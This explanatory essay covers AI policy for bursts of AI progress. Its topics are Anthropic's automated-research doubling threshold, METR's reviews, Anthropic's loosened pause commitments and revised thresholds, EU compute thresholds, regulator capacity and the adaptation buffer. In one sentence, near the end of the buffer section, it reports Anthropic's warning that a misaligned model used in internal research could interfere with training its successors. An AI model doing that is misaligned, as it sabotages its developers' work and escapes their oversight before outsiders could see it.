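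- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

To explain what doubling the rate of progress means, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, a combined gain of 9×. At double that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 81×. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast, as in Cotra's formula. AI can therefore speed up the search for better methods a great deal without crossing the threshold.

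Anthropic has struggled to measure how close it is. Its February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence and considered the report's own evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

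In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less confident still in the private version of the report. There, the company gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

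On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". That week, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

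The two names appear to refer to the same doubling. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold in the August report as a doubling of the pace of progress from its level before AI sped it up, which closely matches the policy. The doubling can serve as an early warning because it should come well before AI can replace every researcher. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach a threshold its models had crossed by mid-July.

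The 95% interval around METR's main estimate of the speed-up extends well to both sides of 2, so no calculation can settle whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2. It has if a plausible doubling is enough, but not if the whole interval must be above 2. The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the number, and a useful threshold would specify both. Anthropic's wording somewhat strengthens the case that it has crossed the threshold, because a doubling that the company expects also counts.

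### What happens when a company crosses its own line

Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to stop training a sufficiently capable model unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

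Under the current policy, a model that crosses the threshold requires an outside review if the public risk report leaves out important information. Anthropic also commits to delaying development or release as needed, but only in two circumstances. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this commitment lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic would then have to match their safeguards before going ahead. In other circumstances, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

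The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company does little if others reach the same point a few months later. But competitors are usually that close, so the commitment to delay will seldom apply. It would apply if a burst at Anthropic alone gave it a clear lead, or if every competitor were already careful.

Anthropic has also moved its thresholds. It added one for AI research in October 2024 and has revised it several times since, most recently a week before the date of the models METR reviewed. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same pace. But if AI doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it, the company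 would see no change until the shortage ended, and then the pace would suddenly double.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thinks its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new definition. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording fits the threat better.

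Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls such rules "serious but not literal". When a company changes a threshold, outsiders find it hard to tell whether it has learned something or is avoiding a limit on itself. One remedy would be to judge every model already in use by the old threshold and apply the new one only to later models.

### How new methods get under a compute threshold

Lawmakers can avoid some of these arguments by using a number that is easier to check. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company can estimate the total before training starts, and poor test results don't lower it.

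But a compute threshold is based on the assumption that capability depends mainly on training compute, and new methods weaken that link. DeepSeek trained V3 with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU limit. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took far less than the further 6.7 × 10^24 or so needed to reach the limit. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the limit. R1 is below the limit even though it scores about 13 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI.

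The EU total includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, because the Act covers training that improves a model before release, but it excludes the compute used to run the model afterwards. A company could run its model for ten times as long on each problem, and get better answers, without changing the total.

Ordinary algorithmic progress has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today will need only about 3 × 10^23 in two years, well below a fixed compute threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would help with gradual progress, but nobody could schedule a reduction for a method that hasn't been invented.

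EU lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The threshold is therefore a first filter, and it can work well if officials also look for models below it that pose a systemic risk.

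### Standing powers and the staff to use them

An agency with standing powers doesn't need to predict which ability will jump next or by how much. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, makes this case in a statement published by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He wants the government to be able to rely on a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

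Others would have government officials do the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that requiring tests before release would be effective only if CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

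A burst would strain that capacity when it mattered most. Suppose five companies each release a frontier model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and one team takes six weeks to assess a model. Four teams can assess about 35 a year, which is enough. If a burst doubles releases to 60, the backlog after a year is about 25 models, or almost nine months of work for the four teams. The agency would have to hold back models that may be harmless or let them through untested. To avoid that choice, it would need spare staff who would look unnecessary in quiet years, and budget cuts tend to remove such jobs first.

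People can also leave their powers unused. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. It hadn't asked for one when The Next Web covered the August report. Congress can already demand documents, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would need no new law or 18-month wait, and could give legislators the evidence missing from the public version of METR's report.

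How much proof an agency must provide before acting also matters. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The government would first have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). An agency bound by that standard would face the evidence dilemma again in court. But a very low standard would let officials block a model for political reasons or to help a competitor.

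### Using the adaptation buffer

Governments and businesses can often prepare for a new AI capability in the months before it spreads, even without new powers over AI companies. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this period the "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It starts when the leading companies reach a capability and ends when the capability becomes cheap and widely available. Toner thinks that trying to stop the spread indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls, so society should use the time to prepare.

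For hacking, the lag of open-weight models suggests that defenders have a buffer of four to seven months. Suppose they need one month to confirm what a new model can do, two to find and fix the flaws it exposes, and three to get the fixes onto people's computers. They would finish a month early if the buffer were seven months, but some users would stay exposed for two months if it were four. Installation is the slowest step, and better AI may not speed it up much, because hospitals and factories can't always restart their machines when a fix comes out. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, as the Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 demonstrated.

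Companies can lengthen the buffer. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public 63 days later, with safeguards against misuse. A company can also waste the buffer by keeping an advance secret. If it tells nobody for three months and a rival publishes a similar model after five, defenders get only two months to prepare.

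The buffer also helps people decide which risks need early action. They can wait for an ability to appear at the frontier if the defence takes less time to build than the ability takes to spread. Otherwise they have to start sooner. New vaccine factories take years to build, so a buffer of a few months wouldn't help a government that hadn't already started. There is no buffer for harm that starts inside an AI company. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model used in the company's own research could interfere with the training of its successors. This could happen before anyone outside the company had access to the model.

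### The cost of acting on a burst that fades

If a government restricts AI because of a burst of progress that then fades, people wait longer for useful products and companies pay for safeguards they didn't yet need. Small developers may suffer most if the rules apply to everyone. The false alarm can also make it harder to win support for acting next time, when the danger may be real.

An example shows when the risk of a false alarm is worth taking. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units, and a lasting burst would cause 50 units of harm without it. Acting now prevents all the harm. Waiting eight months shows whether the burst will last, but by then the safeguard can prevent only half the harm. If p is the chance that the burst lasts, the average cost plus harm is 10 for acting now and p × (10 + 25) for waiting. Acting now is better if p is above 10/35, or about 29%.

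If the government can withdraw the safeguard when the burst fades, a false alarm leads to a loss of only 3 units. The expected loss from acting now is then 3 × (1 − p) + 10 × p, and acting now is better than waiting whenever p is above 11%. If waiting would do no harm, acting early is never worth it. The case for moving early is therefore strongest when the measure is easy to withdraw and the harm is hard to undo. Extra monitoring inside a company is easy to withdraw, so it can be justified on weaker evidence than a permanent licensing system.

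An expiry date makes a rule easy to withdraw, but it takes about eight months of record-setting models to tell a faster trend from a one-off jump. A temporary rule should last at least that long before anyone decides whether to renew it. Suppose a government had responded to Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a three-month rule. By July, the model looked like a one-off jump, and the rule would probably have lapsed. METR didn't publish its evidence of a lasting acceleration until November.
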